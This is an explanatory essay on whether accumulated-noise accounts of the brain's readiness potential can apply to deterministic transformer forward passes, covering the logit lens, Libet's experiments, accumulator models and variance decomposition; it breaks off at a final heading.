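# What counts as noise in a deterministic transformer forward pass

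## Deterministic language models and the brain signal before a voluntary movement

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a score for every possible next piece of text, and a separate rule uses the scores to pick one. Nearly all current large language models use a design called the transformer. Researchers who record the numbers inside a transformer while it runs often find that those numbers predict an output well before it appears. Perhaps the output was already settled by then, and the remaining computation only carried it through. Or perhaps the activity was still fluctuating without direction, happened to cross a threshold, and looks purposeful only when traced back from that moment.

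Neuroscientists have argued for decades over the same two possibilities for a slow electrical signal that precedes voluntary movements. Wandering activity is plausible in a brain, which never does quite the same thing twice. It is much less clear what could wander in a language model, which performs the same arithmetic every time it gets the same input.

### From text to the next token

A transformer works on tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits the word "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two steps. An attention step brings information to each token position from earlier positions but not later ones, and a small feed-forward network then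 transforms the result at each position separately. Both steps add their output to the vector already at that position, and this running total is called the residual stream. In Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), 32 layers in turn add to a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per position.

After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the final position with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. Each comparison gives a logit, the unnormalised score for one possible next token. The computation from input tokens to logits is one forward pass.

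Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case with two numbers per position and four candidate tokens, each standing for an action a customer-support program might take. The final vector is (1.0, 0.5). The stored vector for "look up the order" is (2.0, 1.0), so its logit is 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. The same calculation gives 1.35 for "escalate the case", 1.0 for "ask for clarification" and −1.0 for "deny the request". The softmax function converts the four logits into probabilities of about 0.64, 0.20, 0.14 and 0.02.

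Greedy decoding means always choosing the token with the highest logit, here "look up the order". The logit margin is the gap between the highest logit and the second highest, here 2.5 − 1.35 = 1.15. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) concludes that only differences between logits are meaningful. This makes the margin a natural measure of how secure a greedy choice is. In the toy case, a disturbance changes the choice only if it raises another token's logit by at least 1.15 relative to the highest.

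One forward pass produces one new token. To write a sentence, the program appends each chosen token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

If someone runs the same prompt twice on a model whose weights (the numbers it learned in training) are fixed, the starting vectors are the same both times. The first layer applies the same multiplications and additions to them and passes the same result to the second layer, and so on up to the logits. Greedy decoding then picks the same token, so the next pass also starts from the same text in both runs. Every activation (every internal number, at every layer and position) is therefore identical, however long the output grows. This holds even when tokens tie for first place because, as Hydari and Iqbal note, implementations break ties by a fixed rule, typically in favour of the token with the lowest index.

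*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) states this result for an imagined implementation with infinite precision. Real servers sometimes depart from it because of the hardware and software that run the model, but the function that the weights define is deterministic.

### Depth and token position

A model's activations form a grid, with layers along one axis and token positions along the other. A build-up is activity that grows or becomes more predictive of an output as the output approaches, and it can run along either axis.

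Within a single forward pass, the build-up happens layer by layer. The usual way to see it is the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step to the residual stream at an earlier layer to show which token would have ranked first if the computation had stopped there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a twelve-layer model processing the sequence A B C A B, whose obvious continuation is C. The token C may enter the top 20 candidates at layer 6, climb from there, and reach first place only at the last layer.

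An early lead is weak evidence that a token will be the final prediction, however. Lincroft and colleagues caution that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) measured this in four open models, using a refined lens with a learned correction for each layer. Roughly 60 to 80% of the tokens that ranked first in early layers no longer did by the final layer. Most of these early leaders were very common tokens. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75% of first-layer leaders but only about a third of final predictions.

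Other results look more like a decision. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, gave four models multiple-choice questions with four options and ranked the option labels at every layer. In Qwen3-4B, on a set of science questions, the option that eventually won had an average rank of 2.31 just before layer 25, close to the 2.5 expected by chance, and 1.04 just after the jump there. They describe this as the point at which the model commits to an answer. But they define the layer as the one where the average rank improves most, and some layer must fit that definition, so the jump suggests a commitment only if it is large. It was much smaller elsewhere. In Llama-3.1-8B the jump usually came at layer 18 of 32, and on one harder set of questions the eventual winner still had an average rank of 1.97 after it, so a good deal of reordering happened in later layers.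 Gupta and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Pythia-6.9B, where the valid options rose to the top in the first half of the layers and then kept changing places.

Across token positions, the build-up extends over many forward passes. Many recent models write pages of reasoning before they answer, and the answer may be recoverable from the activations long before it appears in the text. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reasoning Theater* on two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to predict the model's eventual answer. For comparison, they used a second language model to detect from the written reasoning alone whether an answer had emerged.

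On general-knowledge questions, the probes were highly accurate from the start of the reasoning, before the written text revealed the answer. On difficult graduate-level science questions, the two methods improved at more similar rates. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between these rates for DeepSeek-R1 as 0.417 on the general questions and 0.012 on the hard ones. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227. The order in which a response is written therefore need not match the order in which a preference for one answer stabilises. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) starts from this possibility.

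A decoder that chooses tokens at random can add variation to a build-up along the text, because the program feeds each chosen token back in before computing the next one. But it cannot add variation to a build-up across the layers of a single pass, because there is only arithmetic between layers and the decoder acts after the last layer has finished.

### The readiness potential

In 1965 Kornhuber and Deecke described the readiness potential, a slow negative shift in scalp voltage that begins up to a second or more before a self-paced movement. Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983), in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, compared its timing with the moment when people feel that they want to move.

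The five subjects watched a spot of light that circled a clock face once every 2.56 seconds. They flexed the fingers or wrist of the right hand whenever they felt like it, and afterwards reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of the urge to move. Scalp electrodes recorded the brain signal, and a sensor over the forearm muscle marked the start of the movement. The experimenters recorded movements in series of 40, aligned the recordings in each series at the moment the muscle became active, and averaged them.

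On average, subjects reported the urge about 200 milliseconds before the muscle activity. In series where they recalled no planning, the main shift in the brain signal began about 535 milliseconds before the muscle activity, or about 335 milliseconds before the urge. Where they recalled some planning, the signal led the urge by about 800 milliseconds. Because such reports are open to error, Libet and colleagues also had subjects time faint skin pulses delivered at moments they could not know in advance. The subjects placed these about 50 milliseconds too early. Correcting for that bias moves the urge closer to the movement and slightly lengthens the brain signal's lead. Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain can begin to initiate a voluntary act before the person is aware of deciding to act.

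Schurger, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *What Is the Readiness Potential?*, explain that researchers have had to average more than 30 trials to see the signal because it is about ten times weaker than the background activity around it. Libet and colleagues had one averaged curve per series and no measure of how the individual trials varied. The smooth ramp might be present in every trial beneath the background activity, or it might be a product of the averaging, since single trials of quite different shapes can average to the same curve.

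On the early-decision reading, the brain has decided by the time the signal leaves its baseline, and the rest of the build-up follows from that decision. On the late-decision reading, activity fluctuates for some time, and the decision occurs only when it crosses a threshold, very close to the movement itself. The mathematical version of this account adds up a constant push and random noise until the total reaches the threshold. On this reading, much of the ramp comes from the method, because lining up recordings at the movement selects the stretches of activity that ended in a crossing and leaves out those that rose and sank back. If the late-decision reading is right, Libet's subjects may have reported their urges at about the time the decision occurred.

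The dispute is still open. Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023), in *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, point out that nobody has directly measured the fluctuations that the late-decision reading relies on. They also simulated a rival model that starts each trial with a random level and rate of climb, then rises in a straight line with no further randomness. It reproduced the readiness potential about as well. They claim only that the existing data cannot rule out the rival model.

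### Trials that differ and a model that repeats itself

The late-decision reading requires variation between trials. If activity crossed the threshold by chance on one trial, it could have crossed earlier, later or not at all under the same conditions. In *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests*, van Rooyen (2026) adapts a test for brain recordings to language models and observes that scalp voltage changes from trial to trial even when the stimulus does not. A frozen language model has no such variability of its own, so the experimenter has to introduce any variation between trials through the stimuli.

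In Libet's averaging procedure, forty greedy runs of one prompt, in ideal arithmetic, would give forty identical recordings and an average identical to each of them. The output appears at the same place every time, so aligning the runs there does not select for any particular pattern, and any ramp in the average is present in every run. Averaging therefore cannot create a misleading ramp, but this does not establish the early-decision reading. The prompt and the decoding rule together had already fixed the output before the first layer ran, whether or not any internal state came to favour that output along the way.

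Studies of build-up in language models report averages and spreads across many different inputs, each run once. The standard deviation of 1.09 that Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal give for the rank of the eventual answer just before layer 25 therefore describes variation between questions, whereas the spread in a brain study describes variation between attempts at the same task. The closest counterpart in the debate about the brain is probably the straight-line model that Bogler and colleagues simulated, in which all the variation enters at the start and everything afterwards follows from it. They classify it as an early-decision model, which suggests that the late-decision reading cannot be applied to language models unchanged.

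Anyone applying it there has to say what varies, and there are several candidates. Rounding error is the small discrepancy that arises when computers store numbers with limited precision, and it can differ between runs if the hardware adds the same numbers in a different order. Irrelevant input variation means differences between inputs that don't affect the correct answer, such as the names of the people in an arithmetic problem. Prompt changes are small edits to a single input, such as a rewording or an extra space. Sampling temperature controls how widely the choice of token spreads beyond the most likely one when the decoder samples at random instead of decoding greedily. Dropout sets randomly selected activations to zero during training and is normally switched off when the finished model is used.

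## How accumulated noise can produce a build-up before an act

Whether rounding error, prompt changes or any of the other candidates could act as noise in a language model depends on what noise does in the account of the brain. That account can be written exactly as a short equation that is easy to simulate. The equation shows how an average can rise smoothly towards an act even though many of the individual records wandered.

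### The leaky stochastic accumulator

Psychologists often model perceptual decisions as a running total. Evidence adds up, along with some noise, until the total reaches a threshold and the person responds. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, applied the same mechanism to Libet's task, where participants have no evidence that one moment is better than another. In their model the total, x, starts each trial at zero, and at every time step it changes by

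Δx = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt

Here Δt is the length of a time step, one thousandth of a second. The constant push, I, represents the task's demand that participants move before too long. The leak, k, reduces the total in proportion to its current size. The last term is the noise, where ξ is a new random number drawn at each step from a normal distribution centred on zero, and c scales it. A movement follows when x first reaches a threshold, β. Schurger and colleagues set c to 0.1. They chose I = 0.11, k = 0.5 and β = 0.298 because these values best reproduced how long participants waited before moving.

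On the first step the push adds 0.11 × 0.001 = 0.00011, and there is nothing yet to leak. A typical noise term is 0.1 × √0.001, or about 0.003, which is nearly thirty times larger than the push, and it is as likely to be negative as positive. Because the push always has the same sign while the noise terms partly cancel, their totals are about equal over one second, and the push's total is larger over longer periods.

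The leak removes as much as the push adds when x = 0.11 / 0.5 = 0.22, so without noise the total would level off there, about a quarter below the threshold. With noise, it eventually fluctuates around 0.22 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The threshold is about 0.8 standard deviations above that level, so the total usually crosses it within several seconds.

These fluctuations are slow. A random bump in the total decays to 61% of its size after one second and 37% after two, so values close together in time are similar. This is called autocorrelation.

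Schurger and colleagues place the decision at the crossing, roughly 150 milliseconds before the button press, and describe it as a commitment to move now. They compare it to tipping the first in a row of dominoes, which starts the cascade, though someone could still remove a domino further along. Activity before the crossing involves no such commitment, and a very similar rise at another time might have faded without any movement.

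### Why averaging backwards gives a ramp

The source of the ramp is easier to see in a simpler series than the accumulator. Each value in this series equals r times the previous value plus fresh, independent, normally distributed noise, with r between 0 and 1. The series is also stationary, meaning that its average (here zero) and variance don't change over time, so the correlation between neighbouring values is r. The question is where the series stood, on average, n steps before the moments when it is at some level h.

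Applying the rule n times gives

X(t) = rⁿ X(t − n) + later noise

The later noise is independent of X(t − n), so the covariance of the two values is rⁿ times the variance of the series. For normal variables with an average of zero, the expected value of one, given the other, is the observed value times the covariance divided by the variance. The variance cancels, leaving

E[X(t − n) | X(t) = h] = h × rⁿ

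With r = 0.9 and h = 2, the expected value is 0.70 ten steps before the chosen moment, 1.18 five steps before and 1.8 one step before. These values lie on a smooth curve that accelerates towards 2. The series itself has no tendency to rise, and its average over all moments is zero. The curve appears only because someone chose the moments after the fact and looked back from them.

Individual records look quite different from their average. If the series has a standard deviation of 1, the values ten steps before the chosen moment have a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.94, and nearly a quarter of them are still below zero.

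The curve also has no beginning. It gets closer to zero the further back one goes, so any starting point depends on how small a departure the observer can detect. In their 2021 review, Schurger and colleagues argue that if the readiness potential has this curved shape, there is no principled reason to date its onset to one moment rather than another. Libet's argument depends on such a date because he compared the onset with the reported time of the urge to move.

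Time-locked averaging, the method Libet used, selects only the first arrival at h in each trial, so every earlier value must lie below h. This makes the average lower and steeper just before the crossing. In the example, requiring the value one step earlier to be below 2 cuts its expected value from 1.8 to about 1.57, and requiring all earlier values to be below 2 as well lowers it further. Accumulator trials also start at zero rather than in a steady state, so when a crossing comes early, the average includes the initial climb that the push produces. The formula h × rⁿ therefore explains why a ramp appears, but it does not give the exact shape of the readiness potential.

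Schurger and colleagues simulated 1,000 trials, aligned them at the threshold crossing, and averaged the signal leading up to it. They flipped the sign because the readiness potential is a negative voltage. They then compared the result with the average signal from 14 participants, between 3 seconds and 0.15 seconds before the button press. The two curves matched closely (r² = 0.96), although the model's parameters came from the waiting times and not from the brain signal. The match is only in shape, because they scaled the simulated curve to the size of the recorded one.

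The derivation requires records that differ from one another, some correlation over time within each record, and a rule that picks out moments by the level reached. The differences can come from random events in neurons or from anything else that makes the records vary in this way.

### Interrupting people with a click

Recordings that end in a movement cannot show what the activity does at other times. If the accumulated total fluctuates throughout a trial, it will be near the threshold at some moments and far from it at others. People who have to move at an arbitrary moment should then respond faster when the total happens to be near the threshold.

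Schurger and colleagues tested this in 2012 with 13 participants. The task was the same as before, except that a click could sound at an unpredictable time, and participants then had to press the button as fast as they could. In the half second before the click, the scalp voltage was more negative for the fastest third of these responses than for the slowest third. The readiness potential is also a negative shift in voltage. Participants could not have been preparing for the click, because they did not know when it would come.

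However, the participants might have been about to move anyway, so they said "coincidence" whenever the click came just as they were about to press. The experimenters discarded those trials, about 4% of the total. The fast responses were also spread evenly through the trials, whereas they should have clustered late if readiness had grown steadily through each one.

The experiment gives good reason to think that the signal varies even when no spontaneous movement is imminent, and that its level at the click is related to how fast people respond. It does not establish whether the variation arises at random from moment to moment. Schurger and colleagues acknowledge that their study shows only that the readiness potential could reflect spontaneous fluctuations.

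### How much the noise contributes

Researchers infer the model's hidden noise from averages, and Bogler and colleagues doubt that scalp recordings could ever reveal it on single trials. An electrode also picks up many other fluctuations, most of them unrelated to the decision.

Bogler and colleagues also question how the model's supporters describe it. The 2012 paper describes an accumulator "fed solely with internal physiological noise", and later summaries often call the process noise-driven. Bogler and colleagues simulated 10,000 trials with the published parameters and summed each of the two inputs separately until the total crossed the threshold. On average, the push had contributed 0.7 and the noise 0. They compare this to a strong person leaning on a door that will not quite open until a weak person rattles it slightly. Both are necessary, but the strong person supplies most of the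 force.

The summed noise would average 0 here however important the noise was. A general result in probability theory says that a sum of random terms that average zero also averages zero if the adding stops at a moment that depends only on what has happened so far, as a first crossing does, and the average wait is finite. The 0.7 is the push of 0.11 per second multiplied by an average wait of about 6.4 seconds. More than half of it has leaked away by the crossing, when the total is 0.298.

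The calculation shows that the steady input is large and that noise doesn't produce the build-up alone, but noise still matters for when people move. Bogler and colleagues agree that noise accounts for all the differences in waiting time in this model, since the steady input is the same in every trial. Waits are short when the noise adds to that input and long when it works against it. In one simulated trial that lasted 28.7 seconds, the noise was strongly negative overall and helped only briefly at the end.

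Another result counts more heavily against the usual picture, in which the push first brings activity close to the threshold and the brain then waits for a random crossing. In 52.7% of the simulated trials, the crossing came before 5 seconds, the point at which the average total had only just reached about 90% of its final level. These trials have no separate waiting stage. The averaging window also extended 5 seconds back from the crossing, so in these trials it included the initial climb, and part of the simulated ramp is therefore a real rise due to the push.

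But a ramp can appear without that rise. When Bogler and colleagues set the push to zero and lowered the threshold accordingly, the backward average still had the typical shape of the readiness potential, although the simulated waiting times no longer resembled those of the participants.

A later version of the model depends even less on noise to reach the threshold. Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, replaced the independent random terms with "pink" noise, which is correlated over time, like noise in the brain. The best fit had I = 0.1, k = 0.6 and a threshold of 0.1256. As Bogler and colleagues point out, the push alone would take the total towards 0.1 / 0.6 = 0.167, which is above the threshold. On the time scale of the original model, the total would cross the threshold after about 2.3 seconds without any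 noise.

This version correctly predicted two results for the participants from 2012. The shape of the readiness potential varied with the length of the wait, and after longer waits people reported an earlier urge relative to the movement. These results support a role for slowly varying activity, but they don't require the total to stay below the threshold until a random fluctuation pushes it over.

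### A model with no noise during the trial

The straight-line model that Bogler and colleagues simulated is the linear ballistic accumulator, which researchers originally developed for perceptual decisions. In their simulation the starting level was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 4,000, the slope came from a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, and the threshold was 6,000. A trial that starts at 2,000 with a slope of 1 crosses after 4,000 time steps, and one with a slope of 2 crosses after 2,000. Anyone who knew the two numbers could calculate the moment of movement before the line began to rise. (A slope below zero, which these settings give in about three draws out of ten, never reaches the threshold.)

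Trials that each rise in a straight line can produce a curved average. Steep trials are short, so they contribute only to the last part of the record, and the earlier part includes only shallower trials. If the average leaves out trials that have not yet started, the curve will be flat at first and steeper near the crossing, much like the readiness potential.

The ballistic model also predicts the result of the click experiment. If the click comes when the line is already high, less distance remains to the threshold, so the response is faster. This prediction assumes, as the original interpretation of the experiment does, that spontaneous movements and responses to the click share a final path. The click result therefore supports some kind of accumulation towards a threshold, but it doesn't show whether noise enters along the way.

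Within a single trial, the ballistic line never falls, whereas the noisy total can rise most of the way to the threshold and fall again. Recordings of individual trials could distinguish the two models if they were clean enough, but scalp recordings are not.

Recordings from inside animals' brains are cleaner, and both sides have cited the same rat study, by Murakami and colleagues, in support. The rats waited for a large reward and sometimes gave up and took a smaller one. Schurger and colleagues say the study supports their model, because a leaky stochastic accumulator could reproduce the ramping activity of neurons in the secondary motor cortex. Bogler and colleagues looked at when activity predicted how long a rat would wait. Most of the predictive periods fell around the start of the trial or before it, whereas they would expect a signal that feeds the accumulator to be most predictive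 near the steepest part of the rise.

Later work that Schurger and colleagues cite linked the random part of the timing to the secondary motor cortex and the more predictable biases to the medial prefrontal cortex. Perhaps the outcome is partly set at the start and partly left to fluctuation.

### Replies and newer evidence

Defenders of the stochastic accumulator set out most of their case in the 2021 review, two years before the critique by Bogler and colleagues. Their main argument is that their model is simpler. If the decision occurs at the start of the readiness potential, then we need to explain why the movement follows only after a long and variable delay, why the signal is a poor predictor of movements in real time, and why people report deciding so late. They argue that all three are expected if the decision occurs later, when the accumulated activity crosses the threshold. Bogler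 and colleagues reply that the ballistic model is no more complicated, since it doesn't assume a long series of fluctuations that nobody has measured.

Schurger and colleagues also point to signs of a decisive event close to the movement. The pathway from the cortex to the spinal cord abruptly becomes more excitable in the last 100 milliseconds before the muscle contracts, and people seem able to cancel a movement until about 200 milliseconds before it starts. This evidence fits a late decision well, but it would also fit an early decision that people could still revoke. Researchers cannot use it to choose between the accounts unless they agree on how firm a decision has to be.

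*Precursor processes of human self-initiated action* (Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues, 2018) reports a finding that is harder for defenders of the accumulator model to explain. Brain recordings varied less from trial to trial as self-initiated actions approached, which looks like preparation that brings the brain to a consistent state. The 2021 review argues that the accumulator can reproduce this effect if its noise decreases before the movement, and that no change in a signal's average or variability entails intentional preparation. The second point is sound, but requiring the noise to decrease at the right time adds an assumption, which weakens the argument from simplicity.

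Practice may also affect the build-up. *Mesoscale cortex-wide neural dynamics predict self-initiated actions in mice* (2022) reports that, as some mice repeated a lever-pulling task, their brain activity predicted each pull less far in advance. The researchers took this as a sign of learning and preparation, beyond what random fluctuation alone would produce. But an accumulator whose push or threshold changed with practice might behave similarly, so the finding counts mainly against models in which noise alone produces the build-up.

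Work from 2025 has made the late-decision account more plausible without confirming it. In *Spontaneous emergence of slow ramping prior to decision states*, Griffin, Schurger and Garagnani (2025) found that slow ramps arose spontaneously in a network model based on the brain's anatomy. A brain-like network can therefore generate such activity without a separate planning mechanism, although this doesn't establish that human brains do so before a movement. *Probing for intentions* (2025) reports that the early part of the readiness potential does not reflect awareness of preparing to move. By contrast, an earlier experiment described in the 2021 review found a stronger signal before interruptions when participants said they were preparing. Even if the newer result holds up, it doesn't show whether the brain was preparing without awareness or not preparing at all.

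*The time course of neural activity predictive of self-initiated movement* (Jeay-Bizot and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to remove the selection problem. Fifteen participants looked at pictures of nature. In some trials they pressed a button when they wanted the picture to go away, and in others the computer removed it after a similar time. The researchers then trained classifiers to distinguish the two kinds of trial using the neural activity before the picture went away. A build-up was visible about a second before the button press, but the classifiers became reliable only about 100 milliseconds before it.

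Earlier studies had compared activity just before a movement with activity earlier in the same trial. That comparison would show a difference even in pure noise, because the way researchers chose the records makes the last values high, while earlier values are closer to average, as the formula h × rⁿ describes. Jeay-Bizot and colleagues demonstrated the problem with simulations. Using trials without a movement for comparison avoids it, because they are not among the selected records.

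The journal's reviewers praised the design but questioned the conclusion. The claim of a late commitment depends on the conditions not differing earlier, and failing to detect an earlier difference in a sample of 15 people is weak evidence that none exists. Classification was slightly but not significantly above chance earlier than 100 milliseconds before the press. Each classifier also used half a second of data, so one that succeeded at 100 milliseconds before the press could have used activity from as early as 600 milliseconds before it.

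One reviewer added that an early difference would not refute the late-decision account either, since a total that is still accumulating also carries some information about whether it will soon cross the threshold. The study therefore makes it harder to treat the start of the average ramp as the moment of decision, but it does not rule out a weak early signal. In *From intention to action*, a dissertation from the same year, Jeay-Bizot (2026) concludes that neuroscience has yet to find decisions in brain data before people are aware of them, and urges researchers to look for signals that predict specific outcomes, not merely early ones.

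### Random numbers generated in advance

Bogler and colleagues distinguish noise that is objectively random from noise that is random only to an observer who lacks the relevant information. They argue that the late-decision reading depends on which kind the brain has. The 2021 review accepts that the stochastic accumulator model does not settle this, so even a perfect fit to the model would leave the question open.

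The simulations contain only observer-dependent noise. Schurger explains that generating the whole series of pseudo-random numbers before a simulated trial begins, then stepping through it, is most efficient. The input and the rule therefore determine the moment of crossing before the total moves from zero, and a second run with the same numbers would cross at the same step. The ramp still appears in the average because different trials use different numbers.

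## What noise and commitment can mean when the output is already fixed

A greedily decoded transformer may seem a harder case for an accumulation-of-noise account than a simulation that runs on stored random numbers. The argument is that the account requires noise, noise requires physical randomness, and a greedy forward pass has none, so the account cannot apply to it.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion must reject a premise. The premise that a greedy forward pass contains no randomness is true for ideal arithmetic, and rounding error on real hardware complicates it only slightly. The premises that accumulation needs noise and that noise needs randomness are less certain.

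### Accumulation without noise during a run

Heathcote and Love (2012), in *Linear Deterministic Accumulator Models of Simple Choice*, defend models in which all the variation is between one choice and the next. Each possible response has its own total, which rises at a constant rate, and the first total to reach its threshold determines the response. A total reaches its threshold in time T = D / V, where D is the distance from its starting level to the threshold and V is its rate of climb. Bogler and colleagues' ballistic simulation is the special case with a single response.

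Even without noise during the run, such a race can produce errors, and a higher threshold can prevent them. Suppose someone has to decide whether a string of letters is a word, and it is. The total for "word" starts at 0 and climbs by 2 per unit of time, while the total for "not a word" starts at 3 and climbs by 1. With a threshold of 5, the wrong total gets there after 2 units and the right one after 2.5, so the response is an error. With a threshold of 8, the wrong total needs 5 units and the right one only 4, so the response is correct. Gupta and colleagues similarly saw early leaders overtaken in later layers.

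Smith (2023), in *"Reliable organisms from unreliable components" revisited*, argues that models of this kind, which have no errors to average out, do not address the question that originally motivated research on evidence accumulation. In 1956 John von Neumann asked how a brain could compute reliably with neurons that make errors, and his answer was to combine many of them. Adding up evidence over time works in the same way. In early experiments, people's ability to tell brief stimuli apart improved with the square root of the number of presentations, as expected if they were summing independent noisy samples.

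Smith's point applies to a greedy forward pass. The layers don't take repeated noisy readings of the prompt, so adding their outputs together cannot make the result more reliable in von Neumann's sense. But this criticism concerns what deterministic models explain. It doesn't show that a build-up towards a threshold requires noise during the run, since the build-up only needs something that differs between runs.

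Heathcote and Love say that "ballistic" means only that there is no noise within a choice. They say the rate of climb may still change if the stimulus does, so the starting values need not fix the whole path the way they do for a cannonball. In one earlier experiment, the stimulus briefly favoured one response (for 90 milliseconds, for instance) and then switched to favour the other.

A token position in a transformer also receives new information through the attention steps. The path of the vector at the last position is therefore determined by the full prompt, not by the vector's starting value alone. A researcher who watches only this position will see changes that could not have been predicted from its earlier values.

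### Noise from deterministic units

The premise that noise needs physical randomness is the weakest of the three. *Deterministic networks for probabilistic computing* (Jordan, Petrovici and colleagues, 2017) simulates networks of on-off units that have to visit each pattern of activity with a specified frequency. Such networks normally need a random input to every unit. The paper compares private random inputs with a limited pool of shared random sources, then replaces the pool with a second network of deterministic units that excite and inhibit one another.

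In one set of simulations, 100 units each took 200 inputs from 222 sources, so any two units shared about 180 sources. When the sources were random, this overlap made the units' inputs similar and substantially distorted the frequencies. When deterministic units supplied the noise instead, the error fell to nearly the level achieved with private random inputs, because inhibition among those units cancelled most of the similarity. The receiving units needed irregular inputs that were largely independent of one another, whether or not chance had produced them.

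In *Stochasticity from function*, Dold, Bytschok and colleagues (2019) simulated a group of networks with no dedicated noise source. Each network had its own task and received the activity of the others as background, so signals that carried information in one network served as noise in another. Once learning had adjusted the connections, this fully deterministic system was about as precise as one with ideal random components.

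Brains may do the same. Dold and colleagues cite evidence that individual neurons behave largely deterministically. Transmitter release at a single synaptic site is random, but much of this randomness averages out over many sites. This is some reason to doubt that physical chance causes most of the variation in brain recordings, though it is far from proof.

Unlike a transformer's forward pass, these networks contain loops, and the simulations ran long enough for the networks to visit many patterns. When Jordan and colleagues made the connections in the noise network too dense, its activity settled into a fixed state and no longer supplied noise. A forward pass ends after a few dozen layers, which provides very little data for estimating any frequency. Statistics about noise in a transformer therefore have to come mainly from comparing different inputs.

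### Chance, unpredictability and irrelevance

"Noise" can mean physical chance, where exactly the same state of the world could have led to a different result. It can also mean unpredictability for an observer who lacks some relevant information, which Bogler and colleagues call being "epistemically random". Or it can mean a difference that doesn't affect the correct answer to a task, even if someone knows exactly what the difference is.

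Chance, unpredictability and irrelevance don't always occur together. The output of a pseudorandom number generator involves no chance, but nobody can predict it in practice without the starting value. The name of the person in an arithmetic problem is irrelevant even though it is in plain view. The numbers are highly relevant, but someone who hasn't read the problem can't predict them.

Psychologists usually define noise by repetition. *Noise in Cognition* (Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the variability that remains when the same person repeatedly faces very similar choices. For example, people who choose between two gambles of similar expected value reverse their choice about a quarter of the time when they see the same pair again. The paper divides this internal noise into sensory noise, noise in the main computation and noise in the response. It classes variation that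 the experimenter puts into the stimulus as external noise, such as changes in dot size when the task is to judge how many dots there are.

By this definition, a greedy model has only external noise. But the comparison with people is not quite fair, because nobody can return a person's brain to the state it was in the first time. Some of what looks like internal noise in people may come from unmeasured differences.

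The diffusion model is a standard account of two-way choices in which noisy evidence accumulates towards one of two boundaries. Researchers commonly let the average strength of the evidence vary at random from trial to trial, partly to explain why errors tend to be slower than correct responses. In *Can Systematic Drift Rate Variability Replace Random Variability*, Sun, Feuerriegel and Osth (2026) tried to find out how much of this variability identified causes could explain. They define random variability as whatever those causes leave unexplained, so its size depends on what the researchers have measured.

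Sun and colleagues analysed word-recognition data from 132 people who each completed 20 sessions. Their model included facts about each trial, such as how common the word was and whether the person had already recalled it, along with information from scalp recordings. If the random component had only reflected the omission of these facts, it should have shrunk towards zero once they were included. The facts accounted for a lot of variation, but the random component fell very little. Sun and colleagues conclude that some other mechanism must be contributing to the slow errors in these data.

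They also point out that such a replacement can never be complete for people, because nobody can perfectly observe the strength of the evidence on a single trial. It can be complete for a language model, because anyone who has the weights and the prompt can calculate every activation. The model is then unpredictable only to someone who has ignored part of the prompt.

### Splitting the variance of an activation

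The law of total variance makes this precise. Let A be an activation and Z some piece of information about the prompt. Then

Var(A) = E[Var(A | Z)] + Var(E[A | Z])

The first term on the right is the average variance among prompts that share the same Z. The second is the variance between the averages of those groups. Both depend on an ensemble, meaning a set of prompts and their probabilities. The first term is zero if Z is the full prompt, because the activation can then take only one value. It can be positive if Z is only part of the prompt, even though the model computes every activation deterministically.

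Suppose an ensemble has four equally likely prompts. The correct answer is "yes" for two of them, with activations of 1 and 3, and "no" for the other two, with activations of 5 and 7. The overall average is 4 and the squared distances from it are 9, 1, 1 and 9, so the total variance is 5. The averages for the two answers are 2 and 6, so the variance between the groups is 4. Each value is 1 away from its group's average, so the variance within each group is 1. Someone who wants to read the answer from this activation would call 4 of the 5 units of variance signal and 1 noise.

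Suppose now that the prompts with values 1 and 5 are formally worded, and those with values 3 and 7 are casual. Someone studying style would group the same four numbers by wording. The group averages are then 3 and 5, so the variance between groups is 1 and the variance within them is 4. The answer to the question is now the main source of noise. Taking both answer and style into account leaves no variance.

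The signal's share of the variance also depends on the probabilities of the prompts. If "yes" prompts make up 90% of the ensemble, the variance between the answers falls from 4 to 0.9 × 0.1 × 4² = 1.44, while the variance within each answer stays at 1. The signal's share therefore drops from 80% to 59%, although the model and the activations are the same.

Variation that is irrelevant to the correct answer can still change the output. If later layers turn any activation above 2.5 into "no", the model will get the casual "yes" prompt wrong every time, because that prompt's activation is 3. Across the ensemble, however, an irrelevant difference between prompts has pushed the activation over a threshold, which is much of what a threshold-crossing account describes.

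Accumulation also requires a series of contributions, which a transformer's layers supply. Suppose that each of 32 layers adds an amount to the gap between two answers, and that irrelevant differences between prompts give each amount a variance of 1. If the amounts at different layers are uncorrelated across prompts, the total has a variance of 32 and a standard deviation of about 5.7, as in a random walk. If one irrelevant feature instead adds the same amount at every layer for a given prompt, the gap grows in a straight line for each prompt and the total has a standard deviation of 32. Researchers can therefore measure whether a deterministic model behaves more like the noisy accumulator or the ballistic one, once they specify the set of prompts.

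### Choosing the ensemble before looking

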